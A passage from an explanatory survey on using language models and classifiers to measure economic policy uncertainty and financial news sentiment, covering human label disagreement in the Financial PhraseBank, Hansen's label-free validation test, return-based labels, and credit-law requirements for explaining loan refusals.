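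Hartley built both series from the audited articles alone, without the common multiplier. The keyword rule's correlation for 1985 to 2012 then fell to 0.33. Smaller samples explain some of the drop, because Hartley also calculated a separate series for each newspaper, which leaves few articles in each. For 2006 to 2012, which the temporal split held back, the keyword rule's correlation was 0.24. Longformer's was 0.70 when the series counted articles that scored above a threshold and 0.78 when it summed the scores.

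Those years contain only 28 quarters. If the quarters were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.56 for the keyword rule and from 0.44 to 0.85 for Longformer's correlation of 0.70. Longformer very probably matches the auditors more closely than the keyword rule does, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### Choosing a threshold

A keyword rule answers yes or no. With a score, the researcher must decide how high it has to be before an article counts. Hartley set three thresholds on the audit articles and kept them fixed afterwards:

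- 0.40, chosen to find about 85% of the positive articles
- 0.45, chosen to maximise recall minus the share of negative articles wrongly included
- 0.74, chosen so that about 85% of the included articles would be positive

The reported rates imply that, at a threshold of 0.45, Longformer found 407 of the 494 positive articles in the random test set and wrongly included 161 of the 546 negative ones. Adding up the scores requires no threshold and worked best on the audit articles. In a full newspaper archive, however, nearly all articles are irrelevant, and their small scores accumulate. Suppose 500 of 100,000 articles are relevant and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.02. The scores add up to 2,440. If the number of relevant articles doubles, a count of articles above 0.45 also doubles, but the sum of the scores rises by only 18%, to 2,880.

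Hartley then applied Longformer to *American Stories*, a collection of about 360 million articles from scanned newspapers, to build an index for 1800 to 1964. Scanning errors break up words, so the keyword rule matched only 0.003% of these articles. Longformer included between 1% and 3%, depending on the threshold.

It is unknown how many of those are really about policy uncertainty. The model had trained only on articles with both an economy word and an uncertainty word, but now it also had to reject recipes and sports reports. If 0.5% of articles were relevant and the model found 80% of them, wrongly including just 1% of the rest would make more than two-thirds of the included articles irrelevant. Keith and colleagues had a similar problem on a larger scale when their classifier, trained on the same audit, marked about a fifth of all *New York Times* articles as positive.

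A fixed threshold can also become too strict. For an index of African countries, Hartley applied the Llama version to 132,869 Voice of America articles in five languages. Only 21 of them met the strict threshold from the audit.

### The missing link with stock returns

Economists use the index mainly to study what policy uncertainty does to the economy. Arouri, Estay and colleagues (2016), in *Economic policy uncertainty and stock markets*, found that American share returns fell when the index rose. Hartley repeated their basic regression for 1900 to 1950:

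return = a + b × last month's return + c × change in the index + d × last month's change in the index

The return and the changes in the index are in logarithms. With the published historical index, c was −0.033, so a 10% rise in the index went with a return about 0.3 percentage points lower in the same month. Arouri and colleagues had found −0.029. With Longformer's index, c was −0.004 at all three thresholds. Hartley then used FinBERT to label each included article as negative, neutral or positive, and built a separate index from each group. The table gives c, with standard errors in brackets.

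| Index | All articles | Negative articles | Neutral articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published keyword index | −0.033 (0.012) | | |
| Longformer, threshold 0.40 | −0.004 (0.017) | −0.029 (0.013) | 0.001 (0.016) |
| Longformer, threshold 0.45 | −0.004 (0.016) | −0.026 (0.012) | 0.002 (0.015) |
| Longformer, threshold 0.74 | −0.004 (0.010) | −0.010 (0.007) | −0.001 (0.010) |

Hartley concludes that Longformer, the better classifier, selects different articles than a keyword rule does. Journalists tend to use the word "uncertainty" when they are worried, so a keyword rule mostly collects alarming articles. Longformer also includes calm reports on budgets and regulations, as the auditors did. More than 80% of its articles were neutral, and these diluted the 13% to 15% that were negative.

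The link may not have disappeared, because the 95% confidence interval for all articles at the 0.40 threshold runs from about −0.037 to 0.029, which includes the published index's −0.033. Comparing negative with neutral articles gives better evidence, because both come from the same newspapers and the same classifier. The difference between their coefficients is statistically significant at the two lower thresholds (p ≈ 0.02).

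### Why agreement on articles is not enough

An index can follow human labels closely and still give a different answer in a regression, because a yes-or-no label treats all relevant articles as equal. Investors may not. Hartley expresses this as an approximation:

coefficient of the index ≈ w₁ × β₁ + w₂ × β₂ + …

Each β is the relationship between returns and one kind of coverage, such as war or budget disputes. Each w is the weight of that coverage in the index, which depends on how many articles it supplies and how much their number varies. Two indexes could both match the auditors' labels on 80% of articles and still have different coefficients. If β is −0.06 for war and zero for budget disputes, the coefficient is −0.03 for an index with a weight of one half on war and −0.006 for one with a weight of one tenth.

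The statistical correction that Ludwig and colleagues describe would bring both indices closer to the one auditors would have produced, but it would not show which kinds of coverage moved with share prices.

### Examining the admitted articles by topic

Researchers can study what Longformer selects without access to its internals. Hartley took the negative articles at successively higher thresholds and counted words from published lists, including several categories of a Harvard dictionary from the 1960s. These counts can mislead, as the Harvard list of negative words did, but anyone with the articles can repeat them.

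| Negative articles, 1900–1950 | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 851,000 | 58,000 |
| General economic terms per 1,000 words | 22.5 | 26.8 |
| Foreign nations per 1,000 words | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| Military terms per 1,000 words | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Stock market terms per 1,000 words | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Coefficient on the change in the index | −0.029 | 0.001 |

Raising the threshold turned an index that heavily covered war and foreign affairs into one mostly about the domestic economy. A researcher who looked only at precision would have seen an improvement. But the published index deliberately includes war coverage, because Baker and colleagues added "war" and "tariff" to the policy terms for the historical version.

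Hartley infers that articles about war and geopolitics account for the negative relationship with returns. The topic counts are consistent with this, but random variation is a simpler possible explanation for the strict index's smaller coefficient. With only 58,000 articles spread over 51 years and many newspapers, the index must contain a lot of random variation, which pushes a regression coefficient towards zero. Hartley argues against this because the standard error also shrank, from 0.013 to 0.003. But random variation in an explanatory variable can also shrink the standard error, by making the variable more spread out.

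Hartley's results in standardised units imply that the index's monthly changes were roughly three times as large at a threshold of 0.90 as at 0.40. If all the extra variation were noise, the coefficient would shrink to about a ninth of its size, or −0.003. The reported coefficient of 0.001, with a standard error of 0.003, is compatible with that. To separate the two explanations, Hartley could keep the threshold at 0.40 and delete articles at random until 58,000 remained. If the link were still there, the change in topics would be the more likely cause. Noise of this kind cannot explain the contrast between negative and neutral articles, since the neutral group was almost seven times as large and still showed no link.

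### Other explanations for the result

The published index and Longformer's use different newspapers as well as different classifiers. Baker and colleagues used six large newspapers for the historical index, including the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. Hartley used 1,598 newspapers of all sizes for 1900 to 1950. The two indices have a correlation of only 0.33 from 1900 to 1964. Hartley argues that different archives cannot explain why the negative articles in *American Stories* reproduce the published result. But selecting negative articles may pick out the coverage that most resembles that of the big-city papers. Running Longformer on the text of the six papers would be a cleaner test.

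Keith and colleagues made a similar comparison for later years, applying their classifier and the keyword rule to the same *New York Times* articles. The two indices had a correlation of 0.38, so changing the method can change an index a great deal even when the newspaper stays the same. Some of the difference may be classifier error, however, because the classifier marked so many articles as positive.

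The division into negative and neutral articles depends on FinBERT, a second black box. Hartley applied this finance model, without further training, to scanned newspapers from the first half of the twentieth century. It accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so Hartley divided each article into overlapping passages. An article counted as negative if at least one passage was negative and none was positive. Articles with both kinds of passage went into the neutral group, which therefore contains some alarming news. A few hundred human labels would show how well this worked, though readers often disagree about sentiment too.

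Negative articles may also go with low returns because newspapers print gloomy news when share prices fall. Only about one in every 9,000 words is a stock market term at the 0.40 threshold, which suggests that few of the articles are about share prices themselves, but falling markets often coincide with other bad business news. A useful check would be to build an index from negative articles that Longformer had rejected as irrelevant. If it had the same link with returns, the link would be due to bad news in general and not to policy uncertainty.

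### One project's definition

Longformer learned one research project's definition of policy uncertainty. Keith and colleagues had ten analysts and doctoral students relabel 37 of the audited articles using much shorter instructions. The new labels matched the old ones 70% of the time where the original auditors had been unanimous and 50% where they had not. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the long guide partly determined what the student auditors counted as policy uncertainty. One disputed article was an opinion piece urging regulators to let AT&T buy T-Mobile. The writer never said that the outcome was uncertain, but a reader could infer this from the writer's decision to argue for the deal.

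Baker and colleagues explicitly include the economic effects of military action in their definition of policy uncertainty. An article about how a war might disrupt trade therefore belongs in the index, and a threshold that removes it makes the index narrower than the auditors intended. The audit's sampling may explain why such articles score lower. Baker and colleagues sampled more heavily from 1985 to 2011 than from most earlier years, so a 1917 report on shipping may differ from most of the positive articles in Longformer's training data.

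The students also recorded policy areas in the audit, so Hartley could directly check Longformer's recall for each area at each threshold. According to Trust, 4,939 articles were positive, of which 820 concerned national security and terrorism, 659 taxes and 372 monetary policy. If Longformer found 85% of the articles about taxes but only 50% of those about security, the index would understate policy uncertainty during wars, and the overall recall of 82% would not reveal this.

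For *American Stories* itself, someone would have to read the articles. From 1900 to 1950, Longformer included 6.81 million articles at the 0.40 threshold and 1.73 million at 0.74. Reading a random sample of 200 from the roughly five million included only at the lower threshold would be enough to estimate, to within about seven percentage points, what share concern war and what share concern policy uncertainty at all.

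## Financial news sentences on which human readers disagree

The students who audited articles for the policy uncertainty index had a 65-page guide, and two of them still disagreed about a fifth of the articles. People who label financial news usually have much less guidance. Researchers treat these labels as the correct answers when testing a language model, so they count any different answer as the model's mistake.

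The best-known collection of such labels is the Financial PhraseBank, which Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013) created in *Good Debt or Bad Debt* to train and test sentiment classifiers. Bisharat and Hean compared a word list, FinBERT and a prompted model on sentences from this collection that all annotators had labeled the same way.

### How readers labelled the PhraseBank

Malo and colleagues collected English-language news about every company listed in Helsinki and chose 10,000 articles at random. They dropped sentences that contained none of the terms in their financial dictionary, and sampled about 5,000 of the remaining 53,400. Three researchers and 13 master's students at Aalto University's business school labelled the sample. Each person had a month to label about 1,500 sentences, and five to eight people labelled each sentence.

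The readers had to take an investor's point of view and decide whether the news might have a positive, negative or neutral influence on the share price. They had to use only what the sentence stated, without speculating or drawing on what they knew about the company. These two instructions are hard to follow together because the effect of news on a share price depends on what investors already expected. "Profit rose to EUR 5 million" (an invented example) is good news if investors expected 4 million and bad news if they expected 6 million.

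To measure agreement, Malo and colleagues had all sixteen people label the same 150 sentences. On average, two readers gave the same label 74.9% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% for telling positive from negative sentences and 94.2% for negative from neutral, but only 75.2% for positive from neutral. The researchers attribute the lower figure to "company glitter", the habit of describing ordinary business in glowing terms. For example, one sentence stated that a partnership would give a shipping company the chance to update its fleet and become more efficient. Some readers will take this as good news and others as publicity.

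The researchers treated the majority label as the correct answer for each sentence and grouped the sentences by the share of readers who chose it. *FinSentLLM* (2025) reports the accuracy of two OpenAI models on overlapping groups of these sentences. Subtracting each group from the next larger one gives the approximate accuracy at each level of agreement.

| Readers who chose the majority label | Sentences | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 |
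|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,259 | 95% | 93% |
| 75% or more, but not all | 1,189 | 84% | 79% |
| 66% to 75% | 763 | 68% | 67% |
| 50% to 66% | 629 | 55% | 54% |

On the most disputed sentences, the models matched the majority label about 55% of the time. A reader picked at random would match it 50% to 66% of the time, because that is the share of readers who chose it. In the two middle groups, too, the models agreed with the majority about as often as a single reader did. The comparison slightly favors the readers, because each reader's own vote counted toward the majority.

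*Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) measures how ambiguous a sentence is by how much its readers agree. This is reasonable on average, but unanimity also depends on the number of readers. If each reader has a 90% chance of choosing the majority label, five readers will be unanimous on 59% of sentences and eight on only 43%. Bisharat and Hean write that sixteen people labelled each sentence, which would make unanimity much stronger evidence of clarity than it is with five. One careless reader can also move a clear sentence out of the unanimous group.

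### Why human labels may be wrong

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, argues that human labels are often too unreliable to serve as a benchmark because people lose concentration, burn out, and change their standards as they learn the task. Averaging several readers' labels helps only if there are many readers and their errors cancel out. If most readers choose "neutral" when they are unsure, the majority label will be wrong in the same direction each time.

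Annotators sometimes label a text neutral because the instructions allow it for mixed news. Petrocelli, Rollin and colleagues, in *From Human to Scalable Annotation*, asked seven people to rate the tone of Italian economic news from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and allowed them to choose neutral for mixed articles. A rating of 3 could therefore mean that an article was bland or that it contained both very good and very bad news. Agreement was low on the 50 articles that all seven people read, with a kappa of 0.24.

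People also make plain mistakes. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) describes a sentence about a $17.5 million rise in an insurer's underwriting profit. Three crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks, were asked how the amount related to the business. One answered "profit of", one "loss of" and one "no/other relation". The language models agreed with the expert that it was a profit. In another case, the crowd workers correctly recognised one company as a subsidiary of another, while the models called the relationship an agreement.

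More careful readers make errors too. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a human baseline of 82.8% accuracy for questions about company reports. A typical mistake was to take one division's figures for the whole company's. The paper describes this baseline as a best case, because working analysts have tighter deadlines.

Its researchers found some of the human errors by reviewing every answer that had counted against a model in a trial run. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts likewise confirmed label errors that language models had flagged in published datasets. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but nobody reviews the ones that a person and a model share, so the corrections tend to raise the model's measured accuracy.

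Crowd workers may not do the reading themselves. Hansen cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, who estimated that 33% to 46% of them used language models for their tasks. A researcher who checked a model against labels produced this way might be comparing one model with another, and would probably find reassuringly high agreement. The PhraseBank predates this problem, but its labels have been public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. The two OpenAI models' low accuracy on the disputed sentences suggests that they had not memorised many of those labels.

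### Writing new texts from a label

The validation sample that Ludwig and colleagues recommend takes human labels as its target, so it is no help to a researcher who does not trust them. Hansen proposes a test that uses no human labels. It borrows an idea from regression, where economists judge an estimate partly by how well it reproduces the data. Here the label is the estimate and the text is the data:

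1. A language model labels the original text.
2. The same model writes many new texts with that label. The prompt describes the type of document, the topic, the length and the style.
3. Another program, an embedding model, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. The researcher calculates how similar the original is to each new text and takes the average.

score = [cos(y, y₁) + cos(y, y₂) + … + cos(y, y_N)] / N

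Here y is the original text, y₁ to y_N are the new texts, and cos is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

The score needs a threshold because even texts with the same label and topic differ. Hansen has the model write another text from the label and calculates that text's score as if it were the original. Repeating this many times shows what scores to expect from correctly labelled texts. The threshold is the 5th percentile of these scores, so a label fails if the original text scores lower than 95% of the simulated texts.

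One of Hansen's examples, a passage from JPMorgan Chase's annual filing, warns that a fall in oil prices or commercial property values could harm the bank's clients. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when Hansen ran the tests, labelled the passage negative. The passage scored 0.623 against 100 new texts, above the threshold of about 0.620, so the label passed.

The margin of 0.003 is tiny. In another experiment, Hansen gave Claude five labels instead of three. Claude again labelled the passage negative, but the threshold was 0.606. Since the prompts were nearly the same, most of the change probably came from random differences in the generated texts. Another run of the original experiment could easily have reversed the result.

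### The two prerequisite tests

A label could pass because the model writes poor texts, so Hansen adds two conditions. If either fails, the researcher cannot conclude anything about the label.

In *annotation backtranslation*, the model writes texts from a label and then labels them, and at least 90% must get the original label. For the bank filing, all 100 texts did.

*Separation* requires texts written from different labels to differ. If the model wrote the same text for every label, any label would pass. For the bank filing, the negative texts had an average similarity of 0.577 with the positive texts, below the threshold of 0.600, and 0.596 with the neutral texts, below the threshold of 0.621.

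Backtranslation was useful on the five-point scale, which adds "mostly positive" and "mostly negative". Hansen tested five passages, and a news article about falling cryptocurrency prices and a Reddit comment about mortgage rates failed. Claude labelled both "mostly negative", but when it wrote new texts with that label and then classified them, it gave the same label to only 7% of the texts for the article and 5% for the comment. The original labels may still be right, but a category that the model rarely assigns to its own examples is a poor choice for an index. A researcher can run this check in an afternoon without human labels or similarity scores.

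The separation test is less convincing. Its threshold should show how similar two sets of texts are when they have the same label, but the procedure Hansen describes sets it by repeating the comparison between texts with different labels. A score will rarely exceed a threshold based on repetitions of the same comparison, even if the labels make no difference to the texts. Hansen reports 55 separation tests in detail for the five passages, and all passed.

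Hansen's figures allow a more direct check of whether texts generated from the wrong label would also pass. The table compares each passage with texts generated from the label Claude gave it on the three-point scale. The last column shows how similar the same passages were to texts generated from the other two labels.

| Passage and its label | Score of the real passage | Threshold | Average score of texts with other labels |
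|---|---|---|---|
| Bank filing, negative | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.577 and 0.596 |
| News article, negative | 0.605 | 0.591 | 0.569 and 0.560 |
| Federal Reserve speech, negative | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.572 and 0.579 |
| Earnings call, positive | 0.626 | 0.609 | 0.626 and 0.600 |
| Reddit comment, negative | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.611 and 0.612 |

In the top three rows, a typical text with the wrong label would fail, as it should. For the earnings call, a typical neutral text would pass as positive. The result for the Reddit comment is worse, because typical texts written to be positive would pass as negative with higher scores than the real comment, which also passed. These positive texts probably resemble the negative ones because both are short remarks about interest rates.

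The test caught one clear error. Claude answered that the bank filing discussed investments, a topic Hansen had chosen because the filing did not discuss it, and the label failed by a wide margin (0.545 against 0.590). The test also rejected a correct answer, that the earnings call discussed technological developments. Hansen considers the test conservative because every label that passed in these experiments seemed right on a careful reading.

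### Two hundred sentences from the PhraseBank

For a larger trial, Hansen drew 100 PhraseBank sentences on which all readers had agreed and 100 on which only 50% to 66% had chosen the majority label. Claude labelled them using the readers' instructions about the investor's point of view. Sentences that failed a prerequisite were excluded.

| | All readers agreed | 50% to 66% agreed |
|---|---|---|
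| Sentences left after the prerequisite tests | 84 | 82 |
| Claude's label passed Hansen's test | 69 (82%) | 56 (68%) |
| Claude's label matched the human majority | 77 (92%) | 53 (65%) |

Problems were more common among the disputed sentences, by 14 percentage points in Hansen's test and 27 in the comparison with people. Hansen takes the difference between these gaps as a sign that the disputed sentences are less difficult than the human labels suggest. But the comparison with people would show a large gap even for an excellent model, because a label chosen by a narrow majority is less reliable than a unanimous one.

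Claude and the human majority disagreed on 36 sentences, seven from the unanimous group and 29 from the disputed group. The majority labeled all 36 neutral. Claude labeled 31 of them positive and five negative, and 21 of Claude's 36 labels passed the test.

Hansen gives four examples in which the readers may have missed something that matters to investors. Claude gave a positive label to a sentence about machinery ordered for a new plywood mill and to one about a company's right to expand a logistics centre in Russia. It gave a negative label to a sentence about a company's total restructuring costs of about EUR 30 million and to one about a share that did 0.6% worse than the FTSE 100 index, which rose 0.9% that day.

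The human label is defensible in each case, since readers who had to avoid speculation could sensibly answer "neutral" to all four. The restructuring costs may have been old news, and investors often welcome cuts that will save money later. The sentence about the FTSE 100 describes a price movement that has already happened, which is not a reason to expect another. The machinery order is good news for the company that sells the machines, but the mill's owner might have announced the investment months before. Malo and colleagues had noticed this problem in their own classifier, which could not tell from whose point of view to read a sentence.

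Hansen also suggests that people tend to call uncertain cases neutral. If that were common, disputed sentences should have neutral majorities more often than unanimous ones. Based on Malo and colleagues' figures, though, about 55% of the most disputed sentences have a neutral majority, compared with 61% of the unanimous ones. This does not rule out the tendency, because readers easily agree that plainly irrelevant facts are neutral. But the pattern would look the same if Claude labeled sentences positive too readily.

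Combining the two samples shows which labels passed.

| Claude's label | Human majority | Sentences | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 50 | 62% |
| Positive | Neutral | 31 | 52% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 53 | 92% |
| Negative | Negative | 27 | 89% |
| Negative | Neutral | 5 | 100% |

The test result depended mostly on which label Claude chose and much less on whether people agreed with it. Positive labels passed 62% of the time when the human majority agreed and 52% when it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer either side in the argument about neutral sentences.

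It also rejected eight of the 24 positive labels on which Claude and every human reader agreed. At a 5% significance level, it should have rejected only one or two if all 24 were correct. It is hard to believe that a third of such clear cases were wrong. The rejections may have occurred because Claude writes good news more enthusiastically than Finnish companies do.

Discarding every label that fails would distort an index. Claude labelled 63% of the disputed sentences positive, but only 50% of those that passed. If one industry's news contained more positive sentences than another's, the filter would remove a larger share of that industry's labels.

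### Consistency and correctness

Hansen's test can show that a model uses a label consistently when it reads and writes, but a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose it treats any mention of a loss as bad news and labels "Operating loss narrowed" negative. When asked for negative sentences on the same topic, it writes that other companies' losses have narrowed. It then labels these sentences negative too, and they closely resemble the original. Its positive sentences are about rising profits, so the two sets differ. The label passes every test, although investors would welcome a narrower loss.

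Hansen discusses a more extreme version, in which the model labels good news negative and bad news positive, and makes the opposite mistake when it writes. The prerequisites cannot detect these errors because they cancel out. Hansen considers this highly unlikely, because the two sets of errors would have to match perfectly. That is a fair reply for a complete reversal of good and bad, but in the example of the narrowing loss, a single misunderstanding causes both errors, so no coincidence is needed.

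Another of Hansen's arguments implies that such shared errors are more likely. Hansen argues that it is reasonable to expect a language model to both classify and write well, because it uses the same network and parameters for both tasks. This answers the objection that a good classifier need not be a good writer, just as a critic can recognise good prose without being able to write it. But it also means that a misunderstanding of what investors want will probably affect both the model's reading and its writing.

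In the PhraseBank trial, Hansen also included the original sentence in the prompt for the new ones and asked for a similar style and topic, though not necessarily a similar sentiment. This avoided the need to write 200 separate descriptions. But the new sentences will then resemble the original partly because it was in the prompt. If the original is clearly good news, some of its positive sentiment may carry over into sentences that are supposed to be negative. Hansen replies that the separation test prevents the new texts from depending too much on the original, but the test's threshold seems too easy to meet.

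Even a flawless version of the test would not prove that a label is right, because the test assumes the label is valid and rejects it only on strong evidence against it. The 5% level limits how often correct labels should fail, but not how often wrong ones pass. Hansen could estimate the second rate directly by giving the wrong label to sentences on which all readers agreed. A pass would mean very little if "negative" passed for half of the clearly positive sentences, but the method would be a valuable and inexpensive check if it passed for 2% of them.

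Hansen acknowledges that researchers have no agreed truth to compare the two methods against. They must decide whether a correct label is one that people would give or one that a model can turn back into a similar text. Most economists want to know what investors understood, and a human reader's understanding still seems closer to that.

### Share prices as a judge

Some researchers prefer share prices to both human readers and language models because prices depend on what investors did. In *FinMarBa*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2025) start from a PhraseBank sentence that reports a loss of EUR 4.8 million, up from 2.3 million a year earlier. Human readers labeled the sentence negative, but the share price rose the next day. The researchers see this as a fundamental weakness of human labels.

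One study labelled 61,252 headlines by the next-day returns of the shares or other assets they concerned, which GPT-4 identified. A headline counted as positive if the asset's return was above the 60th percentile of its returns over the previous five years, negative if it was below the 30th, and neutral if it was in between. A classifier trained on the earlier headlines did better in simulated trading than FinBERT, which had been trained on the PhraseBank.

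The rule almost guarantees the mix of labels that Lefort and colleagues also present as evidence of quality. They point out that positive labels were the most common, which fits the tendency of share prices to rise. But even if the headlines had nothing to do with prices, about 40% would be labelled positive, 30% neutral and 30% negative. The actual figures were 42%, 26% and 31%.

Other researchers have had the same idea. *Revisiting Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2025) labels tweets by the short-term price trend that followed, and *FinSMART* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, 2026) uses market feedback to train a language model for trading.

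### Training on human, GPT or market labels

Returns can also be used to compare sources of labels, and human readers did well in two recent studies. In *It's the Human Touch! Performance of Large Language Models in Highly-Specific Domains*, Gietzmann, Grossetti and Lewis (2025) trained two identical naïve Bayes classifiers, which are simple models that estimate how strongly each word indicates each category. They trained one on sentences that people had labelled and the other on sentences that ChatGPT had labelled, then used both to measure the tone of more than 175,000 earnings calls.

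Abnormal returns, the part of returns that general market movements do not explain, were about 0.3 percentage points higher when the human-trained measure of tone was one standard deviation higher. For the GPT-trained measure, the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points. The human-trained measure also often contained information that the GPT-trained one lacked, while the reverse was rare.

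Because the classifiers were otherwise identical, the labels must account for the difference. The GPT-trained classifier was highly accurate on ChatGPT's labels but often disagreed with people. A researcher who checked it only against ChatGPT's labels would have missed this disagreement. ChatGPT might still do well if it read the calls directly, because naïve Bayes ignores word order and so loses much of the information a language model can use. When Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models read earnings calls directly, higher sentiment was associated with higher returns for all seven.

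Babolmorad and Massoud (2025), in *Supervising Sentiment Models*, compared simple classifiers of company news trained on human input alone, market reactions alone, or both. Those trained on both consistently explained share returns and trading volume better than those trained on market reactions alone. This is surprising because training only on market reactions should be an advantage when the test also uses market data. Human input apparently helped separate the effect of the news from everything else that moves prices.

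A much smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *How We Tried to Teach Claude to Read Like an Analyst*, Johnsen and Shasharina describe a system that used Claude to judge whether news was good or bad for a company's shares. The prompt required a "neutral" answer unless the article reported something new and specific, such as earnings above forecasts. The two authors, a retired finance professor and a physicist, labelled some headlines themselves and found far more good news than Claude did. The professor agreed with Claude on only 36% of 192 headlines, most of which were chosen because Claude and the physicist had disagreed on them.

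They then loosened the prompt, which raised agreement with the professor to 43% but made Claude worse at forecasting. On 4,296 articles about eight companies, the correlation between its scores and the next day's returns fell from 0.24 to −0.06. Six weeks of data cannot establish that the strict prompt predicts returns, and its correlation was only borderline significant, but it beat the loose prompt in every random resampling of the data.

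### Why returns cannot settle what a sentence means

A reader judges whether the news is good for the company, while the next day's return depends on whether investors change their minds about what the shares are worth. If investors expected a loss of EUR 6 million, a loss of EUR 4.8 million is a pleasant surprise, even if it is twice last year's. The PhraseBank readers could not know what investors expected, so their label may have been correct for the sentence but useless for predicting the share price.

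A next-day return, which Lefort and colleagues use, would also miss most of the market's reaction to a headline. Massoud's slides *Machine Learning* (2019), on earlier work with Babolmorad, give the average abnormal returns around 923 strongly positive headlines about companies' shares or finances. These were 0.18% the day before the headline, 0.36% on the day and 0.07% the day after. Some news reaches investors before journalists write about it, and some headlines merely report that a share has risen.

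The reaction is also small compared with ordinary price movements. Massoud's regressions of abnormal returns on headline sentiment, which also included earlier returns, explained less than 2% of the variation. Suppose good news raises a share price by 0.36% on average and daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%. The return would then be positive after about 57% of good-news headlines. Someone who labelled headlines by the direction of the price would mislabel the other 43% as bad news. As Karaoglu and Gowda stress, recognising bad news in a sentence is a different task from predicting a share price.

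Labels based on returns are also circular for much economic research. An economist who wants to know whether investors react to good news cannot define good news as news after which the price rose. Human labels are a less precise measure of what matters to the market, but they come from a source other than returns.

Returns could still help settle the dispute over neutral sentences if researchers averaged over enough of them. Claude called 26 of the disputed sentences positive that the human majority had called neutral. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 2%, the average for these 26 would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, too large to detect an effect of 0.36 points. At the same rate, the PhraseBank's most disputed sentences would include about 200 such cases, reducing the standard error to 0.14 points. A researcher would have to trace each sentence to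 its company and date, then compare the returns with those for sentences that Claude and the readers both called neutral. Higher returns for the disputed sentences would support Claude's reading. If the returns did not differ, the readers might be right, or investors might have heard the news earlier.

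## What credit law and bank supervisors require

A lender that refuses a loan generally owes the applicant a reason. A bank must also satisfy its examiners, the officials who inspect it, that its models work well enough for their purpose. Outside credit, a fund may lose money by selling shares because a model misread a headline, or an economist's uncertainty index may count the wrong articles, but usually no law gives anyone a right to know why.

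A lender needs different evidence for each of these duties. It can give an accurate reason for one refusal without showing that the model is right about other applicants. An applicant trying to find out which entry in the file was wrong gets no help from a low error rate, though that rate may reassure an examiner.

### A refused loan in the United States

Suppose a bank uses a scoring model to reject a personal loan application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American law against discrimination in lending, treats the refusal as an "adverse action". A rule called Regulation B requires the bank to give the applicant a notice that either states the specific reasons or discloses the right to request them within 60 days, according to the wording quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

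A lender explaining an adverse action cannot simply refer to its internal standards or tell the applicant that the score was too low, according to the rule's text in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. The Federal Reserve's version of the rule, in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 202*, includes sample forms that list common reasons, but a lender cannot tick the closest one if it wasn't the factor it used.

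The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and that it may not leave out a principal one. The lender must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a reason, even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. American law therefore requires the stated reasons to be faithful, but they need not be plausible or detailed.

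The lender also has some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average for applicants who narrowly passed and the other uses the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the refused applicant scored 115 points and needed 165.

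| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 75 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 38 | 40 |
| Loan amount | 25 | 27 | 30 |

The applicant lost the most points on debt (20) and time in the job (18) when compared with applicants who barely passed. When compared with all applicants, they lost the most on payment history (35) and debt (25). A bank that gave two reasons would name a different pair under each method, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

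### Attribution scores and self-explanations as reasons

On a simple scorecard like this one, SHAP reproduces both methods. If it fills hidden fields with values from all applicants, each factor's score equals its gap from the overall average. If it uses only applicants who just passed, each score equals the gap from that group's average. The CFPB accepts any method with substantially similar results, so a bank could make a good case for SHAP here, though simple subtraction would give the same scores.

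The case is weaker for a model that combines factors in complicated ways. A factor there has no fixed number of points to compare with an average, so it is unclear what "substantially similar" would mean. SHAP and LIME can also rank the factors differently, as they did in Pratama and Tseng's loan study. The lender would need evidence that its chosen method finds the factors that led to the refusal.

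The lender's own loan grade was among the most important inputs in that study. "Loan grade" would be an accurate reason, but it comes close to telling the applicant that the score was too low. The bank would do better to trace the grade to the facts behind it, such as a previous default.

An attribution method must also distinguish factors that hurt the applicant from factors that helped. The lender does not have to state the direction of each factor's effect in the notice, but needs to know it to choose the reasons. A method that measures only the size of the effect could list a high income as a reason for refusal.

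A lender could use a language model to write the notice, as long as its reasons are accurate. Phi-2's explanation for the $92,000 loan would probably fail this test because it omitted the largest factor, the loan amount. If a language model makes the decision itself, the lender may have no list of scored factors to compare with the explanation, and would have to change the stated factors and check whether the decision changed.

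Many lenders combine a model with human judgement, and the CFPB's interpretation covers this too. If an application passes the model but a loan officer refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the model's result falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. An officer who reads only a summary written by a language model may honestly give a reason that matches the summary but is wrong about the applicant.

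### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The leading European case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

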